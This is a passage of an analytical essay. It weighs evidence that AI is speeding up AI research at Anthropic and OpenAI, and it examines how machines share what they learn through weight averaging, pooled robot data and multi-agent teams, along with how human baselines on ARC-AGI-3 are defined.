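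That interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how one analyzes the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analyzing them gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the recent rise reflects abilities the models already had. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores less reliable.

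Weighing all this, most of the METR staff on the project estimated that progress was "around twice" the earlier rate, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade. So even if the estimate is right, it supports the third premise's claim that gains are fast much more than its claim that they carry over to cognitive work in general.

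The result also depends on unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR got a higher figure because it included these newer models. Three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. They make it less likely, but a handful of recent models is a small sample for inferring a lasting change of pace.

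### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic, which is a smaller share of the company's total progress. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old rate, the acceleration accounts for half of today's progress, and AI's share is 80 percent of that half, or about 40 percent of the total. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, so the 80 percent applies to October 2026 and not to the whole year.

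Claude mostly assists people in this work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds them up mainly in this way, and less through contributions of its own. According to Bot Mutiny, AI cannot yet produce major advances in the core work of training models without human help, but researchers at the company have seen "signs of life" and think this could soon change. People at Anthropic still choose, check and combine the results, and their speed limits how fast the cycle of self-improvement can run.

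METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That rules out the most familiar explanation for better models but leaves several others.

According to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that a faster increase in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR's result, because training compute is only one of the things a company buys. It also pays for staff, data, experiments and its agents' computing time. Individual OpenAI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. An economist who adds up inputs may record that as spending, while METR would presumably credit the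 resulting work to AI, and both could be right. Naam adds that the economists' analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI.

The feedback loop can sustain itself if each advance makes the next one cheaper, but if each advance requires spending much more on agents, the pace will last only as long as the budget keeps growing.

Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. Naam argues that much of its acceleration in the public record came from starting behind the leaders, and a follower can often reuse ideas that others have already shown to work. METR lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons its figure might be too high. A slow baseline makes later progress look faster. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers would be expected if catching up explained part of the rise, but it doesn't prove that it did.

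New training methods may also produce a burst of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. But these models arrived during METR's baseline period, so the slower rate already includes at least some of their effect. Reasoning models explain the acceleration of 2024 and 2025 better than they explain a further acceleration after October 2025.

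The other possible explanation for the acceleration was model size. Before METR's study, Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times more than earlier models, suggesting it was about five times larger. Such a jump brings new abilities sooner, but size cannot keep growing at that rate. Todd thought this explanation more plausible than an AI-driven feedback loop, though he could not rule out the loop. METR's finding about training compute has since weakened his case, because larger models normally take more compute to train.

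### What Anthropic removed

The evidence behind the 80 percent figure is mostly secret. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can examine some of the reasoning behind the 1.9, but for the role of AI they have to rely almost entirely on METR's judgment. METR says this is more reliance than is ideal, and that even people who saw the hidden evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

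Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a financial interest in how investors saw its progress.

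METR took no payment for the work but used Anthropic's models for free. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had withdrawn a planned check on how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety. These disclosures suggest that METR was honest, but they don't replace the missing data.

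Even if Anthropic published everything, the 80 percent figure would still be an informed estimate of how the past year would have gone without Claude, and people with full access could reasonably disagree about it. Nobody can rerun that year to check, whereas Zhang and colleagues could rerun the Darwin Gödel Machine with self-modification switched off and compare the scores.

### How fast the researchers must be working

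Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have made the company's researchers much more than twice as fast. She works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the removed evidence.

The first step separates ideas from hardware. Better algorithms act as "compute multipliers" because they get more out of the same amount of calculation. A model's effective compute is the multiplier $M$ times the training compute $C$, and the growth rates of two multiplied quantities add up, so $g_{\text{total}} = g_M + g_C$. If total growth doubles while compute grows at its old rate, the growth of the multipliers has to rise by the factor

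$$\frac{2(g_M + g_C) - g_C}{g_M} = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_M}.$$

This factor is 3 if algorithms and compute previously contributed equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra also arrives at 2.5 to 3, but uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step accounts for the computing time researchers need to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor $L$ and experiment compute $K$ matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to $\sqrt{LK}$. If $K$ grows no faster than before, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times.

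Her third step is the difficulty from the table above. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to grow just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months, researchers must be working about ten times as fast, with each getting through ten days of work in one. Giving each researcher a team of ten would usually achieve less than this, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

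The estimate depends mostly on the middle step, which makes a convenient assumption about how much labor matters relative to experiment compute. If labor mattered twice as much as experiment compute, the required speed-up before the third step would be about 3 to 5 times. If it mattered half as much, the range would be 8 to 27. The formula also assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. In a project where people spend half their time waiting for results and can't use that time for anything else, even infinitely fast thinking would only halve the project's total time. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is not the same as experiment compute. If Anthropic also ran many more experiments, its researchers need not have sped up nearly as much.

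Cotra finds support in informal Slack polls of Anthropic's employees. Those who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal on average, twice what employees had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR called the polls very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people answered with little effort and because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The employees' 12 therefore does little to confirm Cotra's 10, and both numbers could be several times too high or too low.

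### What agents finish on their own

The public version of METR's study does not report how often agents succeed at a company's own research work, but OpenAI has published such figures for its agents. In November 2026 it reported that they complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a trained model. OpenAI says that humans are still central to AI development.

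The low score on inference code is surprising at first, because its correctness and speed are usually measurable, which makes writing it closer to a verifiable task than a judgment-heavy one. These measurements help an agent recognize a good solution, but the agent still has to produce one. AlphaEvolve did well on related code, though it could try many versions. An agent in a working company has to fit its change into a large existing system, and may first have to find out what its colleague wants.

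Naam uses these data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in research. He estimates the 80 percent time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that agents complete four times out of five. On real work inside the companies, he puts it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and tool failures. Time horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch index are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google figure.

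Part of that gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on how long a generally skilled programmer takes. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Company researchers are experts in their own code. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would cut the gap to a factor of three or four, which is still substantial.

The 80 percent requirement also makes the horizon look short. Agents that complete about half of two-to-four-hour tasks may reach 80 percent only on 15-minute tasks, if their success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. How much this unreliability matters depends on how quickly a person can spot a failure. The Darwin Gödel Machine could work despite many failed agents because testing them was automatic. A researcher who needs an afternoon to find a subtle mistake in an agent's work gains much less from the agent.

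The success rate also depends on which tasks employees give to agents, and that is unclear. Employees may save difficult problems for agents, or assign them harder work as the models improve, so the rate would understate what agents can do. They may also delegate only tasks they expect an agent to complete, which would inflate the rate. Determining which effect is stronger would require a fixed set of tasks.

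Naam's numbers and METR's are compatible. METR found that AI helps researchers mainly as an assistant, and an assistant that works reliably for 16 minutes at a time can still save a researcher hours over a day. A short horizon is much better evidence against AI soon being able to do the research without people than against AI saving them time.

### Where the trend might lead

Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra summarizes it, defines a dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company has already met it.

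In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so it makes little sense to treat 1.97 and 2 as different findings. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

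The larger dispute is whether the acceleration will compound. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it says it is not confident about this, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. It sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration but does not forecast it. Cotra goes further, writing that a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up feeds the next, implies superintelligence within a year. thezvi draws a similar conclusion about fully automated self-improvement but allows that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. He also quotes Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

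These dates are earlier than many forecasters had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to thezvi. Anthropic's doubling also came several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025 and famous for its early dates.

Naam assesses the same scenario using different evidence and reaches the opposite conclusion. In the scenario's fast version, models would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 they would complete tasks that take more than a year. He calculates that this overestimates the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. The AI Futures Project has since updated its forecasts, but Naam says its leaders still expect an AI takeoff fairly soon. The scenario therefore underestimated how fast Anthropic's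 benchmark scores would rise, but overestimated how much work agents would do unaided.

The forecasts of full automation depend on the second of these catching up. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over a year, so either a feedback loop or a single step to a faster pace could have produced it. Cotra would reply that the faster pace could not have lasted without growing help from AI, but that follows from her model of research, not from anything METR has published. The loop also has to continue when AI goes from assisting people to working on its own, because people who still set the direction and check the results cannot speed up indefinitely.

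Naam accepts that exponential growth would eventually close even a very large gap, but he objects that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict. The rate is uncertain because the period is short and OpenAI revised its method for the November data. To close the 33-fold gap with the present benchmark-based estimate, the horizon on real tasks would have to double about five times. That would take about 20 months if it doubled every four months, or five years if it doubled every year. Agents would also have to improve at the work they now fail most often, such as inference code, since any step that still needs a person would delay the rest of the work.

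## How machines share what they learn, and what it adds

A research agent that finds out why a piece of inference code keeps failing saves its company an afternoon of work. It would save much more time if every other copy of the agent also got the answer. The second premise of the argument is that what one machine learns can reach all the others.

People use "sharing" to mean four different arrangements. Suppose a travel-booking agent discovers, some months after its release, that one airline's website rejects hyphenated surnames. Whether another copy of the agent benefits from this discovery depends on which arrangement is used.

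| What the machines share | How it works | Does the lesson about hyphens reach another copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | A developer trains one network and installs copies on many computers | No, because nothing passes between the copies afterwards |
| Training updates | Machines train copies of one network on different data and combine the changes to the weights | Yes, but only if the weights are still changing |
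| Data | Machines send records of their experience to one place, where a developer trains a network on them | Perhaps, in the next version |
| Messages, notes and skills | A running agent writes text or code for other agents | Yes, if the other agents read it and can use it |

Deployed models normally have frozen weights, so a thousand copies of the booking agent could hit the same problem on the same website and each have to solve it separately.

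### Hinton's argument

The best-known argument for the power of sharing comes from Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, a Nobel laureate who spent decades working on neural networks. Hinton (2023) points out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that exactly the same digital network can run on two different computers, whereas two brains differ in their neurons and wiring. A complete list of the connection strengths in one person's brain would therefore be useless to anyone else. People can pass on what they know only through words and actions that others learn to imitate, which is slow.

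Thousands of identical networks can each study different data, work out how their weights should change, and then average the changes, so that every copy benefits from data it has never processed. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he describes 10,000 copies on 10,000 computers sharing their weights, and agrees with the interviewer that this is like telepathy.

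In a June 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton said that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits and that people are lucky to exchange 10 bits per second, the same figure that Pratt used. He said networks that average a trillion weights exchange "trillions of bits a second", which makes them billions of times better at sharing information. Two weeks earlier, he had said millions, according to the abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. The bit rates he gave in the interview imply at least 100 billion. These numbers are best read as illustrations of a very large gap.

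They also measure different things. The trillions are digits sent between machines, while the 10 bits are a rough estimate of meaningful content. In Hinton's example of learning, one connection strength moves from 2.4 to 2.5, and many such changes may add up to very little new ability. A short sentence like "the bridge is closed", on the other hand, can change a driver's whole route. A better comparison would measure how much each side improves at a task per hour of sharing, but Hinton doesn't offer one.

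His argument is sound for the narrow case he describes. The networks must have the same design and matching weights, so a Claude model and a GPT model could not average their weights. One could learn from the other's outputs, but that is much closer to how people teach each other. The networks also need a fast connection, and they must still be learning when they share, which excludes most deployed chatbots.

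### Averaging the weights

The standard method for sharing updates between distant machines is federated learning, in which many machines train on their own data and a server averages their weights. McMahan, Moore and colleagues developed it at Google for phones (*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, 2016). Typed messages and photos are useful training data, but people may not want to upload them because they are private. Federated learning lets each phone keep its data and upload only an update to the model.

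In each round, the server sends the current weights to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains its copy for a while and returns the result. If phone $k$ has $n_k$ examples, all the selected phones together have $n$, and $w_k$ is the value of some weight after training on phone $k$, the new shared value is

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k.$$

Suppose one phone has 100 examples and ends with a weight of 2.0, while another has 300 examples and ends with 4.0. The average is $\frac{100}{400} \times 2.0 + \frac{300}{400} \times 4.0 = 3.5$. It is closer to 4.0 because the second phone had three times as much data. The server averages every weight in the network this way.

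If each phone takes only a single training step, averaging is exactly as good as putting all the data in one place. All the phones start from the same weight $w$, and phone $k$ moves it to $w - \eta g_k$, where $g_k$ is the slope of the error on that phone's data and $\eta$ is the step size. The average is therefore

$$w - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k,$$

and the sum in this expression is the slope of the error on all the data combined. One computer holding everyone's messages would have taken the same step.

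Sending weights after every step would be far too slow for phones, so McMahan and colleagues let each phone take many steps between rounds. They report that this cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. They assumed that a phone uploads at most about a megabyte per second and takes part only while charging and on free Wi-Fi. At that speed, a phone could upload one of their networks for recognizing handwritten digits, which had 1.7 million weights, in a few seconds. A network with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take 23 days. Sharing the trillions of bits per second that Hinton describes requires the wiring of a data center.

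Once the machines take many training steps on their own, combining their results is no longer guaranteed to be exact, and they need to start from the same point. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each network on its own set of 600 images. Averaging their weights produced a network much worse than either one if the two had started with different random weights, but better than both if they had started with the same ones.

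Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when both have learned the same thing. For example, a network with two weights might multiply its input by $a$ and then by $b$. If one copy has learned $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, and another has learned $a = 4$ and $b = 1$, both multiply their input by 4. Their average has $a = b = 2.5$, so it multiplies by 6.25 instead of 4. Large networks have a vast number of equivalent sets of weights like these, and networks that start with different weights will usually settle into different sets.

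### When the machines have different data

A shared starting point doesn't help enough if the machines then learn from very different data. Suppose two machines have equal amounts of data and share a single weight $w$. The first machine's error is $w^2$, which is lowest at $w = 0$. The second machine's error is $9(w-10)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 10$ and rises nine times as much for the same distance from its best value. Their combined error is lowest at $w = 9$, where it is 90. But if each machine trains until its own error is lowest, the server averages 0 and 10 and gets 5, where the combined error is 250. Another round won't help, because each machine will return to its own best value. Averaging after every small step would have led them to 9, but it would have required much more communication.

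Zhao and colleagues tested an extreme version in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018), in which each machine had examples from only one category, as if one phone had only pictures of cats and another only pictures of trucks. Accuracy fell by as much as 55 percent. Adding a small common set of examples to every machine recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it gave up some of the separation between machines that made the method attractive.

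This is a problem for the idea that machines should learn from one another, because a machine with unusual experience has the most to teach. Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If a thousand booking agents with equal amounts of data took part in a round and only one had dealt with the airline that rejects hyphens, its change would count for a thousandth of the average. The lesson would reach the others only if many agents had met the same problem or the server gave that agent extra weight.

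Keeping the data on the phone does not guarantee privacy either. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update to a simple word-counting model can reveal exactly which words a user typed. They consider the combined update of a deep network harder to attack, but not impossible.

### Pooling the experience of robots

For differently built robots, pooling data is usually more practical than averaging weights, because a network that controls one robot may not even have the right number of outputs for another. When Kuffner introduced the term "cloud robotics" in 2010, the idea was that robots would use the cloud to store and look up knowledge that would not fit on board. The Google robots that pooled their experience in 2016 were all similar, which left open whether a robot could learn from one with a different body.

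In 2023, Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration of 21 institutions, combined more than a million recorded episodes from 22 types of robot and trained a single model, RT-1-X, on a selection of them. In laboratories that had contributed small datasets, RT-1-X succeeded about 50 percent more often on average than the method each laboratory had developed for its own robot. Where a robot already had plenty of data, RT-1-X did no better than a model trained on that robot's data alone. Only a much larger model, RT-2-X, benefited from the combined data in those cases.

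The most useful comparison tested Google's robot on skills that were missing from its own data but present in the data for a different arm, the WidowX. RT-2-X succeeded 75.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.3 percent for its predecessor, which had trained without the pooled robot data. When the researchers removed the main WidowX dataset and kept the others, the success rate was 42.8 percent. A large part of the gain therefore came from skills in the WidowX data that transferred to Google's robot.

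Two results from 2025 suggest that robots can benefit from what other types of robot have learned. Physical Intelligence reported that 97.6 percent of the examples in the first stage of training its π0.5 model came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks. Leaving out the data from other types of robot made the model clearly worse at those tasks. Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could perform tasks on a humanoid that it had been trained to do only on a two-armed tabletop robot, and vice versa. Both companies were reporting on their own products, but the π0.5 tests at least included the right control, a version of the same model trained without the shared data.

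This is good evidence that pooled experience helps robots, but weaker evidence for Kuffner's idea that every robot learns from all the others. Much of the pooled data shows a robot under a person's remote control, so the robots are largely sharing human skill. People also assembled the datasets and trained the models before any robot used them. If one robot learns to open a stiff drawer, the others will benefit only after someone collects its recordings and trains a new version of the model.

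### One agent or several

Agents can share what they learn without changing any weights, because a scaffold's prompts, memory and tools are text or code that one agent can send to another in seconds. Moving the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffolds between models worked well in some cases and hardly at all in others.

Agents can also work on a task together and share what they find. Many early reports of success with such teams compared them with a single agent that had done far less work. If five agents each spend an hour on a problem, they spend five hours in total, and a single agent might have done as well with five hours.

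Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, therefore gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and limit on total working steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The teams came in four designs. In the independent design, the agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized design, one agent assigned the work and checked the results. In the decentralized design, the agents debated one another. The hybrid design combined a central coordinator with some direct exchange between agents.

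The table gives average success rates. The last column shows how the worst of the four designs compared with a single agent.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | +5.6% | −11% |
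| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Averaged over all the tasks and designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. But results varied greatly, depending mostly on whether the work divides into parts that agents can do separately.

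Financial analysis is easy to split among several agents. One can read the regulatory news, another the company's official filings, and a third can study its operations, while a coordinator combines their findings. A single agent has to do these in turn and tends to cover each one thinly. Crafting an object in Minecraft can't usefully be split this way. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into a grid and crafts the wall. Teams of agents assigned one member to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the crafting was necessary, and the messages about the other two jobs used up effort that the task needed.

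Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks, since there is less left to gain and coordination takes as much work as before. If that holds, teams will become less useful as models improve, at least on any given set of tasks. The rule is rough, since single agents scored 62.9 percent on the office tasks and a decentralized team still did slightly better. The results for software repair and command-line work come from only 20 tasks per combination. The full statistical model has 20 parameters, including many measures of coordination, but explains only 37.3 percent of the variation in new combinations. A version with just the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0 percent.

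Later comparisons have mostly found that teams have only a small advantage over single agents when budgets are equal. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tuned both a single agent and a team that split planning from execution. With equal numbers of model calls, the team finished 1.5 percentage points ahead, a difference that chance could easily produce. With two to three times as much computing, the team tied with the single agent at 73.9 percent.

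*PACE* (2026) examines many comparisons between teams of AI agents and single models. In the 96 that matched the amount of text the models produced while thinking, teams scored 0.7 percentage points lower on average and did better a third of the time. These 96 covered only two kinds of team. In one exception, with roughly equal computation, agents that debated or combined their answers scored 1.3 and 2.7 points higher than a single model that answered repeatedly and took the most common answer.

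Information theory offers a reason to expect single agents to outperform teams. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes Tran and Kiela's argument, from a basic result in that field, that a summary can never hold more information about a problem than the material it summarizes. An agent that works from another agent's summary therefore has at most the information the other agent had, and usually less. But the argument assumes that an agent makes good use of all its information, and models often perform worse as the record of their work grows longer.

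A made-up example shows how these two effects compete. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a fresh agent fails at 1 percent of steps. At that rate, it would finish the task 37 percent of the time. If the growing record raises its average failure rate to 2 percent, it will finish 13 percent of the time. If 20 fresh agents instead do five steps each, and each of the 19 handoffs loses something essential 0.5 percent of the time, the team will finish 33 percent of the time. If each handoff loses something essential more than about 5 percent of the time, the single agent does better.

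*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* measured both effects on a ledger-reconciliation task, with the same thinking budget for each step. From those measurements, it correctly predicted that a chain of agents doing five steps each would beat a single agent at every length tested. The paper also cites a system that completed a million steps without an error by giving each step to a separate agent. Dividing the work can therefore help even when the agents have nothing new to teach one another, because each one starts with a short, relevant record.

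How many agents to use depends partly on how much text they have to process. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when teams of agents built web applications, the text processed per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but the total kept rising as the team grew. These figures don't show whether the larger teams built better applications.

### Why copies make the same mistakes

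Asking several people for their opinion helps because they tend to be wrong about different things. If three advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority of them will be right 78 percent of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority will be right no more often than a single adviser.

Copies of a network are much closer to the second case. Given the same question, they compute the same probabilities for the next word, and their answers differ only because each word is drawn at random from those probabilities. If training has left a false belief in the weights, all the copies have it.

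The effect is simple to calculate. Let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two agents' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one agent's error. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies AI agents that trade in financial markets, gives the variance of the average of $N$ agents as

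$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2.$$

Adding agents shrinks the first term, but the second stays the same however many there are. Dividing $\sigma^2$ by this expression gives the number of truly independent agents that would do equally well,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + \rho\,(N-1)},$$

which is also the formula in *Think More or Read More?* (2026).

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the correlation between agents using the same model was 0.679 on forecasting questions. Ten such agents are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand to fewer than 1.5. When ten of them traded in a simulated prediction market, they were right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single agent. The margin of error was about five points, so the market may not have been worse, but the result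 shows no improvement from using ten agents.

Using different models helps, but only to a limited extent. In the same study, the correlation between different models was 0.396, so ten different models would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, and adding more could never raise that above about 2.5. Models from different companies train on much of the same text and go through similar tuning, which may be why their mistakes overlap.

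On other tasks, variety among agents helps more. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that two agents with different models and different assigned personas did better than 16 identical agents, whether the agents voted or debated. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), different models' scores on a molecule-design task were negatively correlated, so one model tended to do well where another did badly. On a route-planning task, the scores were positively correlated, at 0.38 to 0.50, and mixing models offered less benefit.

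Agents can lose what variety they have by talking to each other. *The Interaction Tax* compared a system whose agents refine solutions together with a much simpler method that generates several solutions separately and keeps the best. On the route-planning problem, the cooperating agents' routes were about 5 percent longer than the simpler method's with one model and 7 percent longer with another. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that interacting agents overlooked similar security flaws in code. In a simulated hiring task, sharing made the group worse because a single biased agent passed its bias to the rest, and the bias remained after the researchers removed that agent.

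One advantage of shared mistakes is that a developer can fix them in every copy by correcting the weights once, which nobody can do for a profession whose members share a misconception. Where a computer can check the answers, a group needs only one member to be right, but copies that fail on the same problems add little beyond the first few attempts.

### What today's leading systems share

The companies behind the leading chatbots use all four arrangements, at very different speeds. During training, thousands of chips hold copies of one network or its parts and combine their updates after every step or every few steps. This is Hinton's form of sharing, and it allows training runs as large as OpenAI's. It improves performance mainly by letting one network learn from far more data than a single computer could process in a reasonable time.

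When training ends, the developer copies the finished weights to the machines that serve customers, and the exchange of updates stops. Federated learning can continue after a product's release, and Google has used it to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard, but those networks are tiny compared with a chatbot's. Large models instead learn from use when the developer pools conversations and records of agents' work, where its terms and users' settings allow, and selects some to train the next version. The lesson about hyphens might reach every copy this way, but it could take months, and the developer might not select the records that contain it.

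In the meantime, agents share what they learn as text, through messages, common notes and files of instructions for doing a job. Sharing through text loses most of the speed in Hinton's comparison. By his estimate, a note of 100 sentences contains about 10,000 bits, which would take a person 17 minutes to absorb at 10 bits per second. Machines still have an advantage over people, because a model can process the note in seconds and thousands of copies can do so at once. But the note doesn't change the model's weights. It helps only when the scaffold gives it to the right copy at the right time, and if the first agent was wrong about the airline, every copy that reads the note will repeat the mistake.

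## What "outperform humans at most cognitive tasks" means

Suppose an AI booking agent makes 100 reservations an hour and gets two wrong, while an experienced travel agent makes ten and gets none wrong. Most customers would prefer the AI if its mistakes were easy to spot and cancel, but the person if each mistake left a family stranded at an airport. A trainee might be slower than the AI and make more mistakes. Anyone who asserts the fourth premise, that machines exceed humans on most cognitive tasks, therefore has to specify which humans, how reliable the work must be, what it may cost and how to count the tasks.

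### The people in the baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks as the AI. The baseline for ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra did well, is unusually well documented. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, members of the public came to a test center in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and got one attempt at each game, with no instructions. The benchmark's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), adds that ARC Prize did not select participants for any special skill and paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved.

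About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. On that basis, it says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, which doesn't mean that a typical person can. In the records ARC Prize released for the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, are harder for people too.

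The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level of a game, ARC Prize ranks the players who completed it by how many actions they took, and the median player's count becomes the baseline $h$. An AI system that completes the level in $a$ actions scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a limit on the extra credit for beating the baseline. A system that needs 20 actions where the median player needed 10 gets 25 percent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. A total of 62.7 percent could therefore come from a system that finishes every game but always uses 26 percent more actions than the baseline. It could also come from one that matches the baseline in about 63 percent of the games and gets nowhere in the rest.

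Each level's baseline excludes people who gave up on it, so the "median player" is the median of those who succeeded, which is a stricter standard than the average participant's performance. Someone who finished 42 percent of the games would score far below 100 percent, even with partial credit for the others, and might not score much higher than the 62.7 percent Astra achieved with ARC Prize's standard scaffold.

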